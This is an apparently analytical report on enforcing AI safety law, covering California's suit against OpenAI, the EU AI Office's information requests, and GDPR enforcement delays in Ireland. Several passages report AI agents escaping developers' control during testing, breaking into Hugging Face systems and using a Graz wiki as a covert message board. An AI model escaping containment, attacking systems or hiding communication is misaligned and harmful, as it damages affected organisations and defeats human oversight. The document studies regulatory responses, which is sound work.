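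A filing brings the defendant legal fees and embarrassment, but it is not a formal decision. California sued Johnson & Johnson in 2016, won at trial in 2020 and was still defending the penalty on appeal in 2022. OpenAI might settle much sooner, particularly if it wants to reassure investors. If it doesn't settle early, a developer deciding today how much to spend on containment could reasonably expect any penalty to be years away.

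The suit is much less encouraging about SB 53. A little over six months after the law took effect, hundreds of agents escaped their developer's control, one of the dangers it was written to address, yet Attorney General Bonta put two older laws on the front of his complaint. Even if a violation of SB 53 turns out to be the "unlawful" act in one claim, he could have brought the case without it. Developers have learned that he will act when an incident has a victim and makes headlines, but almost nothing about what happens to a company that skips a step in its framework and harms nobody, which is what the Midas Project accused OpenAI of in February.

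SB 53 may be contributing indirectly, because it requires developers to publish promises that the state can later call deceptive. This would be useful, but only if the promises are specific enough to be false, and OpenAI's SB 53 framework is fairly vague.

### What could block the state

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws by passing a federal one. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't cancel a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. According to Barmann, Congress also had a comprehensive AI bill before it when Bonta sued, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported,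 but had not passed it.

Federal pre-emption threatens SB 53 much more than it threatens the suit against OpenAI. The House's moratorium had an exception for generally applicable laws that treat AI like other technology, and both laws cited on the front of Bonta's complaint apply to every kind of business. A similar exception in a new federal law would probably let the suit continue even if SB 53 were pre-empted. Congress might hesitate to pre-empt general laws as well, because in the letter of 3 August attorneys general from 15 Republican-led offices relied on their own states' consumer laws against OpenAI, and they would not welcome losing them.

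AI companies can also challenge state laws under the Constitution. In December 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Bonta in federal court to block a different California law, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that a dataset is valuable partly because competitors don't know what is in it, so forcing a company to reveal the contents destroys its property.

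That argument would be weaker against SB 53, which allows developers to remove trade secrets from the documents they publish. A free speech challenge might be more dangerous. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53 similarly forces it to publish opinions on the controversial subject of how likely its products are to cause a catastrophe. California would answer that a safety framework describes a company's own practices, much like a warning label describes a product. If the developer won, the state could lose the published frameworks and risk summaries that make false safety claims easier to prove, but it could still sue over false claims a company chose to make.

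## The AI Office's first requests for information

The AI Office took its first formal step on 24 August 2026, 22 days after its enforcement powers began, when it sent requests for information to AI companies around the world. This was about five weeks before California announced its subpoena to OpenAI. The Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the summer's break-ins. By 6 December it had only asked questions, and lawyers disputed whether the AI Act covers the break-ins, because they happened while the companies were testing their models.

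### A year of informal talks

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office could not compel providers to answer its questions. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, calls the Office's approach in that period "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The results depended on each company's cooperation. When the Commission became concerned about models that were unusually good at hacking, OpenAI offered it access unprompted. Anthropic held "four to five meetings" with the Commission about its Mythos model without agreeing to give access, according to The Decoder. It also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access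 to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's powers began, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that by 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a later version, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission's new powers may have helped, but there is no public sign that it had to use them. ENISA's tests also don't count as an evaluation under the AI Act, which only the Commission can order.

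OpenAI and Anthropic both informally told the Commission about their break-ins before they told the public, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 31 July, two days before the powers began, a Commission official said that the companies were still sending information and that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally".

### What the AI Office asked in August

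Mätzler dates the first requests to 24 August and gives their title as "Simple request for information". Two news outlets reported them on 26 August, so the date of 29 August in a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), can't be right. One of the two news reports, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), quotes a spokesman as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

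The requests covered copyright and safety. The other report of 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, gives the figure of more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, so the safety questions probably went to far fewer companies. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions.

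The copyright questions attracted less attention than the safety ones, but they could more easily lead to a formal decision because the AI Office can check whether a developer has published a summary without testing its model. It must also check when the model came onto the market, since developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply.

Virkkunen named three topics for the safety questions:

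- **Security.** The Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, so that neither people nor an AI can steal a model.
- **External evaluation.** It asked how much access companies give to outside evaluators, and what they do with safety recommendations from outside.
- **Monitoring of use.** It asked how companies keep watch on what people do with a model after its release.

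By October, Virkkunen was describing the security questions in terms closer to the summer's events. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), she told the AI Act's Scientific Panel on 9 October that the questions covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler. The article explicitly requires security. It also requires providers to evaluate their models but doesn't say that outsiders must take part, so a provider that uses no external evaluators hasn't necessarily broken the law. The Code of Practice calls for independent evaluators in most cases, so a company that signed it would find their absence harder to justify.

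The AI Office did not send the safety questions to every leading developer. Virkkunen explained that it had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Regnier said the same in September, and Cornelißen cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office. This gives companies a sensible incentive to talk to the office, since doing so spares them some formal demands. But a company could use informal talks to delay questions that it has a legal duty to answer truthfully.

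### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic received a second round

In October several outlets reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but it was unclear whether the requests were new. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) carried an interview on 12 October in which Virkkunen named both companies and said that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Two days later Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins.

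Virkkunen may simply have been naming companies that received the August requests. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring, the same topics as in August. Inside IT treats the names as an addition to the earlier news about 30 companies. In early September, Huxiu had already listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the recipients, though it noted that the Commission had not published a full list.

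The evidence for a new round of requests is better. In mid-September the Commission said only that it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which fits its explanation that most companies already in dialogue with it had not received formal requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the AI Office wrote to the two companies after deciding that the documents they had supplied voluntarily were insufficient. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, also dates both companies' requests to October.

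The questions had changed too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November report that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for "additional information" about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Descriptions of the August requests did not mention these topics.

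So OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly received a separate set of questions about the incidents, some weeks after the general requests of August. The November report is more likely to describe the October requests in more detail than to describe a further round, because Stanciuc's account of the October requests also mentions details of the breaches and possible effects on EU organisations. It remains unconfirmed whether the two companies had also received the August letter.

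Other companies can learn more from a second round of requests than from the August ones. If the AI Office let OpenAI and Anthropic answer informally, found the answers inadequate and then sent formal questions, cooperating delayed the formal questions by about two months. If the two companies were merely among 30 recipients of a standard letter, nobody can tell how the office reacts to a poor answer.

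### What a simple request obliges a company to do

The phrase "simple request" comes from EU competition law, under which the Commission can ask for information in two ways. A company can't be fined for ignoring a simple request, but it can be fined for giving an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission wants to force a reply, it adopts a formal decision. The company can then be fined for not replying as well, but it can also challenge the decision in court.

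Article 91 of the AI Act describes only one kind of request, and a company that fails to comply with it can be fined up to 3% of turnover. Read literally, the Act allows a fine for ignoring even a "simple" request. Euractiv describes a gentler practice, in which the Commission sends a new request if a company doesn't answer, and the company risks a fine only if it fails to answer that one. The AI Office appears to have borrowed the two stages from competition law, perhaps because the EU's courts would be more willing to uphold a fine if the company had ignored a clear final demand.

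Under the gentler practice, a company that stays silent may get a second chance, but a misleading reply can lead to a fine under either reading. A company with something to hide is therefore safer delaying than answering falsely. The practice slows the AI Office somewhat, but companies must still answer its requests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both replied, according to a Commission spokesperson whom Stanciuc quotes. No company is publicly known to have refused. A provider that thinks the Act doesn't cover its tests can say so in its reply and still supply the information, which is much less risky than ignoring the request and turning out to be wrong.

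### From a request to a fine

The Commission's detailed procedure for fines took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office had gained its new powers eight days earlier, so at first it had no detailed rules for imposing fines.

After reading the replies, the office can ask for more information, invite the company to a structured dialogue, or decide to evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's procedural rules, a decision demanding access to a model must specify the technical means of access and set a time limit. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company can't prevent proper testing by providing a slow connection. The Commission must check whether any outside expert it chooses has had ties to the company in the previous 12 months, and the company can object to the choice.

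The Commission can do all of this before it opens proceedings, the formal stage that can end in a fine. Opening proceedings does not establish that a company broke the law, and it gives the Commission few extra powers of investigation. Mainly, it makes the case harder to drop quietly. The AI Office can stop pursuing a request for information without telling anyone, but once the Commission has opened proceedings and found no grounds for a fine, it must close them by a decision. It can reopen them if it relied on misleading information or if the company breaks a binding commitment. The rule on closing proceedings sets no deadline, so the Commission could still leave a case open for years.

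If the Commission thinks a company has broken the law, it sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can ask to see the Commission's file only after that. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can read nearly everything, but its own staff see a version without other parties' business secrets. The lawyers and experts have one week to ask for wider disclosure. They must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end.

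These safeguards could lead to a lot of argument in a case about how a company secures its most valuable model. But the only fixed period a company is guaranteed for its defence is the 21 days it has to answer the preliminary findings. The time between a request and a fine therefore depends mostly on how quickly the Commission works.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so no other regulator can take over if it works slowly. National authorities supervise most other AI systems.

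### Staff, experts and tip-offs

The Commission had a small team for this work. Stan put the evaluation unit at 36 staff. Three days later, McNeil (2026) wrote in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The figures are close enough that they may describe the same team. If all 38 were additional, the total would be about 74.

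Even with 36 people, the larger number, the office would have only about one for each of the more than 30 companies it had just written to. The same people might also have to test models, study incident reports and prepare cases. Colleagues elsewhere in the Commission presumably handle some of the copyright questions. Christoph cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

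Outside scientists make up for some of the shortage. The AI Office appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser and can draw on the 60 members of the Scientific Panel. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a company a request for information, if the panel can justify the need. When Virkkunen met the panel in October, its experts warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models without adequate cybersecurity and safety practices. According to Bot Mutiny, the experts also feared that many incidents might go unreported.

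Insiders could help uncover those incidents through the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which the office launched before its enforcement powers began. The office can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. A company that builds on a general-purpose model can file a complaint, and if the complaint leads to proceedings, the company can give its views before the Commission closes the case.

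Outside watchdogs have a weaker position. The European Commission says the general complaint tool is for alleged breaches by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises, meaning finished products. Only companies that build on models can use the separate channel for complaints about them. A group such as the Midas Project could write to the AI Office about a model, but it would have no formal role in the case. The Commission has not published how many tips or complaints it has received, so outsiders can't tell how much the tools have improved its chances of detecting a breach.

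Another weakness is that the heaviest duties depend largely on what companies declare about themselves. Pour Demain and other groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, raised this problem in an open letter in November. They wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, for example about how much computing power they used or how their models performed in tests. Requests for information don't solve this problem, because a small office still needs some way to find out whether a long and plausible answer is true.

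### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing

The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before a model goes on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

Huxiu explains how this exemption fits with the Act's other definitions. A company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market, which means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. The duties to assess risks, protect the model and report incidents all fall on providers. A company therefore seems to have none of these duties for a model it has never released, even if that model is powerful enough to carry systemic risk.

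Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, took this position, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing and that its drafters had not envisaged agents escaping from tests. He also thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. The ordinary meaning of the words supports him. EU product law treats supply as a commercial activity, and a model that breaks into someone's server has not been supplied to anyone. Courts also tend to be cautious about reading a definition broadly when the result could be a fine of hundreds of millions of euros.

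An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the AI Office would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase", but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

The comparison doesn't help the Commission much, because the Act applies when a company places a model on the market, not whenever a model affects the market. A leaked virus can do enormous damage without becoming a product. Governments deal with that danger through rules for laboratories, and the AI Act lacks rules of roughly that kind.

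The Commission has a stronger argument in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little purpose if a company's actions before release could never count. The Act's preamble also says that providers should take appropriate measures throughout a model's life, and it mentions serious incidents caused by a model's development. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the main training run as the start of that life. On this view, a company that sells a model in the EU must also answer for how it handled the risks while building it. The people who spoke to Bloomberg seem to have had this argument in mind, since Stanciuc reports that they thought the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

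This argument works only for a model that reaches the EU market, so release dates may matter a good deal. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June and the full version in July, around the time that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model attacked Hugging Face. If Sol was already available in the EU at the time of the attack, the exemption would not protect OpenAI's tests of it, because they took place after its release. OpenAI could respond that a test version without its usual filters was a different model, but under the Commission's guidelines, a provider's later changes to a model generally count as part of the same model's lifecycle.

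Scannell is probably right about the unreleased model, unless OpenAI later put it on the EU market. According to Cornelißen, the Commission would not comment when journalists asked in September which versions were available in the EU.

Another difficulty, which has received less attention, is that the break-ins happened before 2 August 2026, when the Act's article on fines began to apply. Providers already had duties before then, but EU law generally forbids punishing conduct with a penalty that did not exist at the time. The Commission could more safely fine a breach that continued after that date, such as a poor risk assessment that a company never corrected. This may be why it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their practices since the incidents, although it could have had many other reasons.

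The Commission might be able to fine OpenAI for reporting an incident late. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about it. Regnier would not say when the report had arrived. The Next Web reported, in an article Cornelißen cites, that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI waited through August before reporting a serious incident, the delay would fall within the period when the Commission can impose fines. But the posts may not have done enough harm to count as a serious incident, and OpenAI may have filed the report as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

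If the exemption covers most testing, the AI Act has much the same gap as SB 53, since nearly all the known incidents of this kind happened before release. The Commission may be looking for another way to fill it. In September Virkkunen told Axios (2026) that the EU was working on a framework for testing models before release. She did not say it would be mandatory, and the US government's equivalent is voluntary.

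### The threat to recall models

The Commission's language in September was much tougher than its actions had been. At a press briefing on 11 September, Regnier said it was "high time" for the companies to "get their house in order". He added that the Act was no longer "just a set of rules on paper", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Over the next 12 weeks, the AI Office sent more questions but did not announce an evaluation of any model, a request for corrective measures or a binding commitment from any company.

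Regnier may not have been bluffing, even though the office didn't order a recall. He was answering a journalist's question, and he limited the threat to extreme cases. The office could also hardly justify a recall while it was still finding out what had happened.

However, a recall would be an odd response to these incidents. The escapes happened inside the companies' own testing programmes, which could continue in the United States after the model was withdrawn from European customers. The Commission could still use the loss of sales to put pressure on a company, but a recall would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model, and they would certainly complain. Companies therefore have reason to doubt that the Commission would carry out the threat.

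Virkkunen's remarks raise the same doubt. In the interview published on 12 October, she said a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity weeks earlier, but there is no public sign that the AI Office asked OpenAI to restrict the model in the EU.

The November open letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the plan, telling Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

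There is no similar report about any other provider. The Chinese companies that Virkkunen mentioned remain unnamed. Borak lists Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but Bloomberg's report concerns only OpenAI and Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in September that it was investigating several AI companies over possible harm to consumers, and in October it reportedly demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

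OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code of Practice and told the Commission about their break-ins before the public knew. Meta, which did not sign, was supposed to face closer scrutiny. If the first formal investigations cover only the two signatories, other developers may wonder what they gain by signing the Code and coming forward early. The Commission could reassure them by reducing fines for companies that cooperate this way, or by showing that it questions companies that volunteer less just as closely.

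## The first years of GDPR enforcement

The AI Office has had its powers for only four months, but the EU has been fining technology companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for much longer. The GDPR, which governs how organisations collect and use personal data, began to apply on 25 May 2018. For the most serious breaches, regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. These limits are slightly higher than the AI Act's limits for general-purpose models.

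France fined Google within eight months of the GDPR taking effect. Ireland, which was responsible for supervising most of the other large technology companies, took two and a half years to fine one of them. By April 2026, Ireland had imposed about €4 billion in fines and collected about €20 million.

### The one-stop shop

National authorities enforce the GDPR, so a company like Facebook, with users in every EU country, could face dozens of parallel investigations. To prevent this, the law's "one-stop shop" makes the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment the "lead authority" for its cross-border cases.

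The lead authority investigates and writes a draft decision, which it sends to the authorities of other countries whose residents the case affects. They have four weeks to object. If the lead authority doesn't accept their objections, it refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities sit. The board's ruling binds the lead authority, which then issues the final decision.

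The other authorities can therefore force a lead authority to change its draft, but they can do little to make it write one, and can take only short emergency measures while they wait.

Most of them waited for Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because Google, Meta, Twitter, LinkedIn and TikTok put their European headquarters in Dublin. The Next Web's *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban* calls the Irish authority the "de facto enforcer" of EU privacy law and notes persistent criticism that it is too lenient. The AI Act avoids this bottleneck by giving the European Commission sole responsibility for general-purpose models.

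### Why France could act first

Two campaign groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, complained about Google to the French authority, the CNIL, in the week the GDPR took effect. According to its announcement, which the European Data Protection Board republished as *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), the CNIL sent the complaints to its European counterparts on 1 June 2018 to determine which authority should lead. They concluded that there was no lead authority because Google had no main establishment in the EU for this purpose. Google had a headquarters in Dublin, but its Irish company had no power to decide how Google used the data in question. Any national authority could therefore act.

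The facts were also easy to check, and the CNIL didn't need internal documents to prove them. In September its inspectors followed the steps for creating a Google account on an Android phone. They found that some essential information took five or six actions to reach, and that Google had pre-ticked the box for personalised advertising. The CNIL fined Google €50 million on 21 January 2019, and France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in June 2020.

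On 22 January 2019, the day after the fine, Google made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, so later cases went to the Irish regulator.

### The Irish decisions

Ireland issued its first GDPR fine in April 2020, 22 months after the GDPR began to apply. It fined Tusla, the state's child and family agency, €75,000. Its first fine against a large technology company came eight months later. This table lists the main decisions. Months are counted to the date of the decision, which is sometimes a week or two before the announcement. The last column counts from the opening of the investigation.

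| Decision | Authority | Company | Fine | Months since May 2018 | Months of investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | France | Google | €50 million | 8 | 8 |
| December 2020 | Ireland | Twitter | €450,000 | 30 | 23 |
| August 2021 | Ireland | WhatsApp | €225 million | 39 | 32 |
| May 2023 | Ireland | Meta | €1.2 billion | 60 | 33 |
| April 2025 | Ireland | TikTok | €530 million | 83 | 43 |
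| September 2026 | Ireland | Google | €403 million | 100 | 79 |

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2020) fined Twitter €450,000 for reporting a data breach too late and documenting it poorly. The commission called the fine "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", while the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, called it "meagre". ICCL's *Today’s Twitter decision exposes a dismal view* (2020) lists seven national authorities that disagreed with how Ireland had handled the case. The case was the first dispute to reach the European Data Protection Board.

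The board had a much larger effect on the WhatsApp case, which concerned how clearly the company told people what it did with their data. Ireland's draft proposed a fine of €30–50 million, according to the law firm Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations*. Eight authorities objected. Ireland's Data Protection Commission acknowledges in its *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* that the board gave it a "clear instruction" to increase the amount. The final fine was €225 million, at least four and a half times what Ireland had proposed.

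Ireland's Data Protection Commission found that Meta had unlawfully sent Facebook users' data to the United States. It spent almost two years preparing a draft decision, which proposed to make the company stop but not to fine it. Four of the 47 other authorities objected to the draft because they wanted a fine as well as the suspension. The Irish authority's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US* records its view that anything beyond the suspension would not be "appropriate, proportionate and necessary". The European Data Protection Board overruled it and set the starting point for calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum. The board's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023) calls the result the largest GDPR fine ever.

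The largest fine of 2025 was €530 million, which Ireland imposed on TikTok for letting employees in China access European users' data without telling those users. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over how it handled people's location data. That investigation covered Google's conduct only up to 4 February 2020, more than six years before the fine, and Google had already changed several of the practices involved by the time it was fined.

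On 13 November 2026, Italy's data protection authority decided to fine Meta a still larger amount, €805 million, over the Facebook app's access to photo galleries on about 20 million Android phones (Kitson, 2026, *Italy slaps Meta with €805m fine*). The case did not go through the one-stop-shop, and the decision explains why the Italian authority handled it instead of the Irish one, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta can halve Italy's €805m Facebook fine by complying, decision shows*. One possible reason is that the EU has separate rules on reading information stored on people's devices, which each country enforces for itself. France has used those rules for years to fine Google and others over cookies without waiting for Ireland.

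### How many cases Ireland left open

The fines in the table come from cases that Ireland finished. In its 2021 report *Europe's enforcement paralysis*, ICCL calculated that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved more than three years after the GDPR took effect. ICCL called Ireland the bottleneck for enforcement against big technology companies across the EU.

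The Irish authority disputed that account and published its own statistics in 2022. By its count, it had concluded more than 60% of the cross-border complaints it had handled as lead authority since May 2018.

Both figures can be right because they measure different things. ICCL counted cases that had produced a draft decision for the other authorities. The Irish authority counted every complaint it had closed, including those where the company and the complainant reached an "amicable resolution". Someone who wants a company to delete their data may be happy with that. But an amicable resolution contains no finding that the company broke the law, so other companies learn nothing from it.

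Ireland still relies heavily on these settlements. It submitted 163 amicable resolutions to the other authorities in 2025, 41% more than the year before, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report*. ICCL's measure is the better guide to whether a company should fear a sanction, though 98% slightly overstates the problem because some of those cases were only months old, and France was unusual in needing just eight months.

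### Why it took so long

People who follow the GDPR tend to blame the delay on the parts of it they already disliked. Some of these explanations can be tested against the dates of the Irish cases.

Disagreement between authorities made the fines larger and the cases somewhat longer, but the Irish authority took up most of the time in each case before it sent the others a draft. It sent out its Twitter draft in May 2020, its WhatsApp draft in December 2020 and its Meta draft in July 2022. The remaining steps, including the objections, the board's ruling and the final decision, took about seven, eight and ten months respectively, or between a quarter and a third of each case.

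**Staff and budgets.** Ireland's authority had about 110 staff at the end of 2018 to supervise several of the world's richest companies, as well as every hospital, school and shop in the country. Its budget rose from about €12 million in 2018 to €23 million in 2022, but the cases it opened after 2018 did not go faster. ICCL also pointed out that Spain's authority had produced ten times as many draft decisions on a smaller budget, although many of Spain's cases were probably simpler.

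The number of new cases has also kept growing. In 2025 the Irish authority received 16,160 new cases of all kinds, 45% more than in 2024, and concluded 11,734, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026). A shortage of staff clearly explains part of the delay, but more money did not end it.

Ireland earns a lot from the companies it regulates. Meta's Irish unit alone had a corporation tax charge of €478 million last year. If the authority were protecting these companies in the national interest, it would presumably handle their cases slowly and everyone else's quickly.

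Ireland's Data Protection Commission has been slow with public bodies as well as large technology companies. In December 2025 it fined the University of Limerick €98,000. The commission's case numbers include the year and month an inquiry opened, and this one opened in July 2019, so it took 77 months. That is almost as long as the Google location case, although no government had reason to fear that a public university would leave Ireland. A case against a Dublin education board took nearly six years and ended in a fine of €125,000. The inquiry into the operator of Tinder took 82 months and ended in a fine of €11 million in November 2026 (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

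National interest is a more plausible explanation for the size of the fines, since the other authorities wanted Ireland to be tougher in all three of the disputes described above. But the Meta case doesn't fit this explanation well, because Ireland itself proposed the order to stop sending data to the United States, which could have hurt Facebook more than a fine.

Irish authorities have good reason to expect a court to examine every step they take. A court had stopped the Meta inquiry until May 2021, nine months after the inquiry began. TikTok appealed against its 2025 fine on 11 grounds and won permission to bring a broader challenge against Ireland and its attorney general (The Irish Times, *TikTok given High Court permission to challenge €530m fine*, 2025). An authority that expects such challenges will give a company every chance to comment and then recheck its own work.

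That caution may be reasonable in a €1 billion case, but it hardly explains why a university had to wait more than six years. The most likely cause is that the authority applied the same slow, painstaking procedure to large and small cases, with too few people to run it. Luxembourg's experience suggests the problem isn't only Irish. Its regulator, which leads on Amazon, took almost 38 months from the start of the GDPR to fine the company €746 million in July 2021.

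The recent cases may also have taken longer because the authority is clearing a backlog, not because it is getting slower. Any inquiry that opened in early 2020 and ended in late 2026 is long by definition. A fair comparison would include inquiries that opened recently, many of which haven't finished.

### How much the companies have paid

Under Irish law, a company doesn't owe a data protection fine until a court confirms it. If the company doesn't appeal, the authority must ask the Circuit Court to confirm the fine, and the company then has 28 days to pay. If the company appeals, the authority can't collect the fine until the appeal is over.

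The Data Protection Commission's *Fines* lists 35 penalties up to April 2026, totalling €4.04 billion. The Commission had collected 21 of them, worth about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. Most of the amount collected came from a single €17 million fine that Meta did not contest. The Irish Examiner's *Data watchdog to collect nearly €18m in GDPR-related fines* reports that a court confirmed that fine and five others in late 2022. Companies and public bodies had appealed against 12 penalties, including every one above €17 million.

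Press reports have understated how much of the smaller fines was collected. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) puts the amount paid from the 2020 fines at €75,000, less than 10% of the total, but the authority lists all six of those fines as collected. The newspaper's yearly figures match the amount collected in each calendar year, not the amount eventually paid from that year's fines.

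Big technology companies appeal their fines, whereas small organisations pay them. Appealing is attractive even to a company that expects to lose, because it delays payment. WhatsApp's €225 million fine was five years old in August 2026. At the 10% discount rate used earlier for the hypothetical AI developer, a five-year delay cuts the fine's present cost to about €140 million, unless a court adds interest.

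A company that goes to court in Italy gives up a large discount, whereas in Ireland it gains years in which it can keep the money. The Italian authority started its calculation of Meta's fine at €700 million, about a tenth of the legal maximum, and added €105 million, partly for what it considered poor cooperation. Rijo reports that Meta can close the case for half the total, €402.5 million, if it complies with the authority's orders and pays before the deadline to appeal.

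Meta's Irish arm has nevertheless set aside €4 billion for data fines, according to The Irish Times' *Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines* (2026). In April, Meta had about €2.6 billion in Irish fines under appeal, not counting WhatsApp's. Companies generally make such provisions when they think they will probably have to pay. In terms of the expected-sanction formula, Meta seems to take *q* and *S* seriously, and the appeals mostly increase *t*.

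### What the courts have done

The courts have been slow as well. WhatsApp challenged the European board's decision directly before the EU's General Court, which ruled that the company had no right to do so. The EU's highest court disagreed on 10 February 2026 and sent the case back, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The action brought by WhatsApp Ireland against Binding Decision 1/2021* (2026). By then, four and a half years had passed since the fine, and the EU's judges had not yet decided the challenge itself.

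TikTok's case moved faster. In April 2026 Ireland's Supreme Court confirmed that the company did not have to pay its fine or stop transferring data to China during its appeal, as the Irish Examiner's *Supreme Court finds for TikTok* reports. In June the High Court rejected most of TikTok's arguments and agreed that the company had broken the law. It also rejected TikTok's claim that a company need only satisfy itself that data is safe abroad, ruling that a regulator can examine the company's assessment and decide whether it was good enough.

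But the court found two errors. The authority had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law, and had dismissed TikTok's new privacy measures without giving its reasons, according to *The TikTok Decision* (2026) by the law firm Arthur Cox. The judge set aside the corrective orders and told the authority to reconsider them. According to The Next Web, TikTok could keep sending data to China in the meantime. The fine stood for the moment, but its size was undecided. The judge dealt with that question separately on 30 June, in *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (Mulcahy, 2026). TikTok had not paid by late September, when The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) put total collections at barely €20 million.

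The TikTok ruling partly justifies the authority's caution, since one neglected document lost the authority an order that had taken 43 months to prepare. The ruling is also encouraging for regulators that have to judge technical safety, because the authority only had to find a serious gap in the company's own assessment, not prove what Chinese officials could do with the data.

### Whether companies complied in the meantime

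Slow enforcement would matter less if companies had obeyed the GDPR anyway. Researchers have studied compliance mostly on websites and apps, where they can observe it from outside.

Companies quickly made the compliance changes that users could see. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling et al., 2019) tracked 6,579 popular websites across the EU before and after GDPR took effect in May 2018. The share with a cookie notice rose from about 46% in January to 62% after that date, and most sites that already had a privacy policy updated it.

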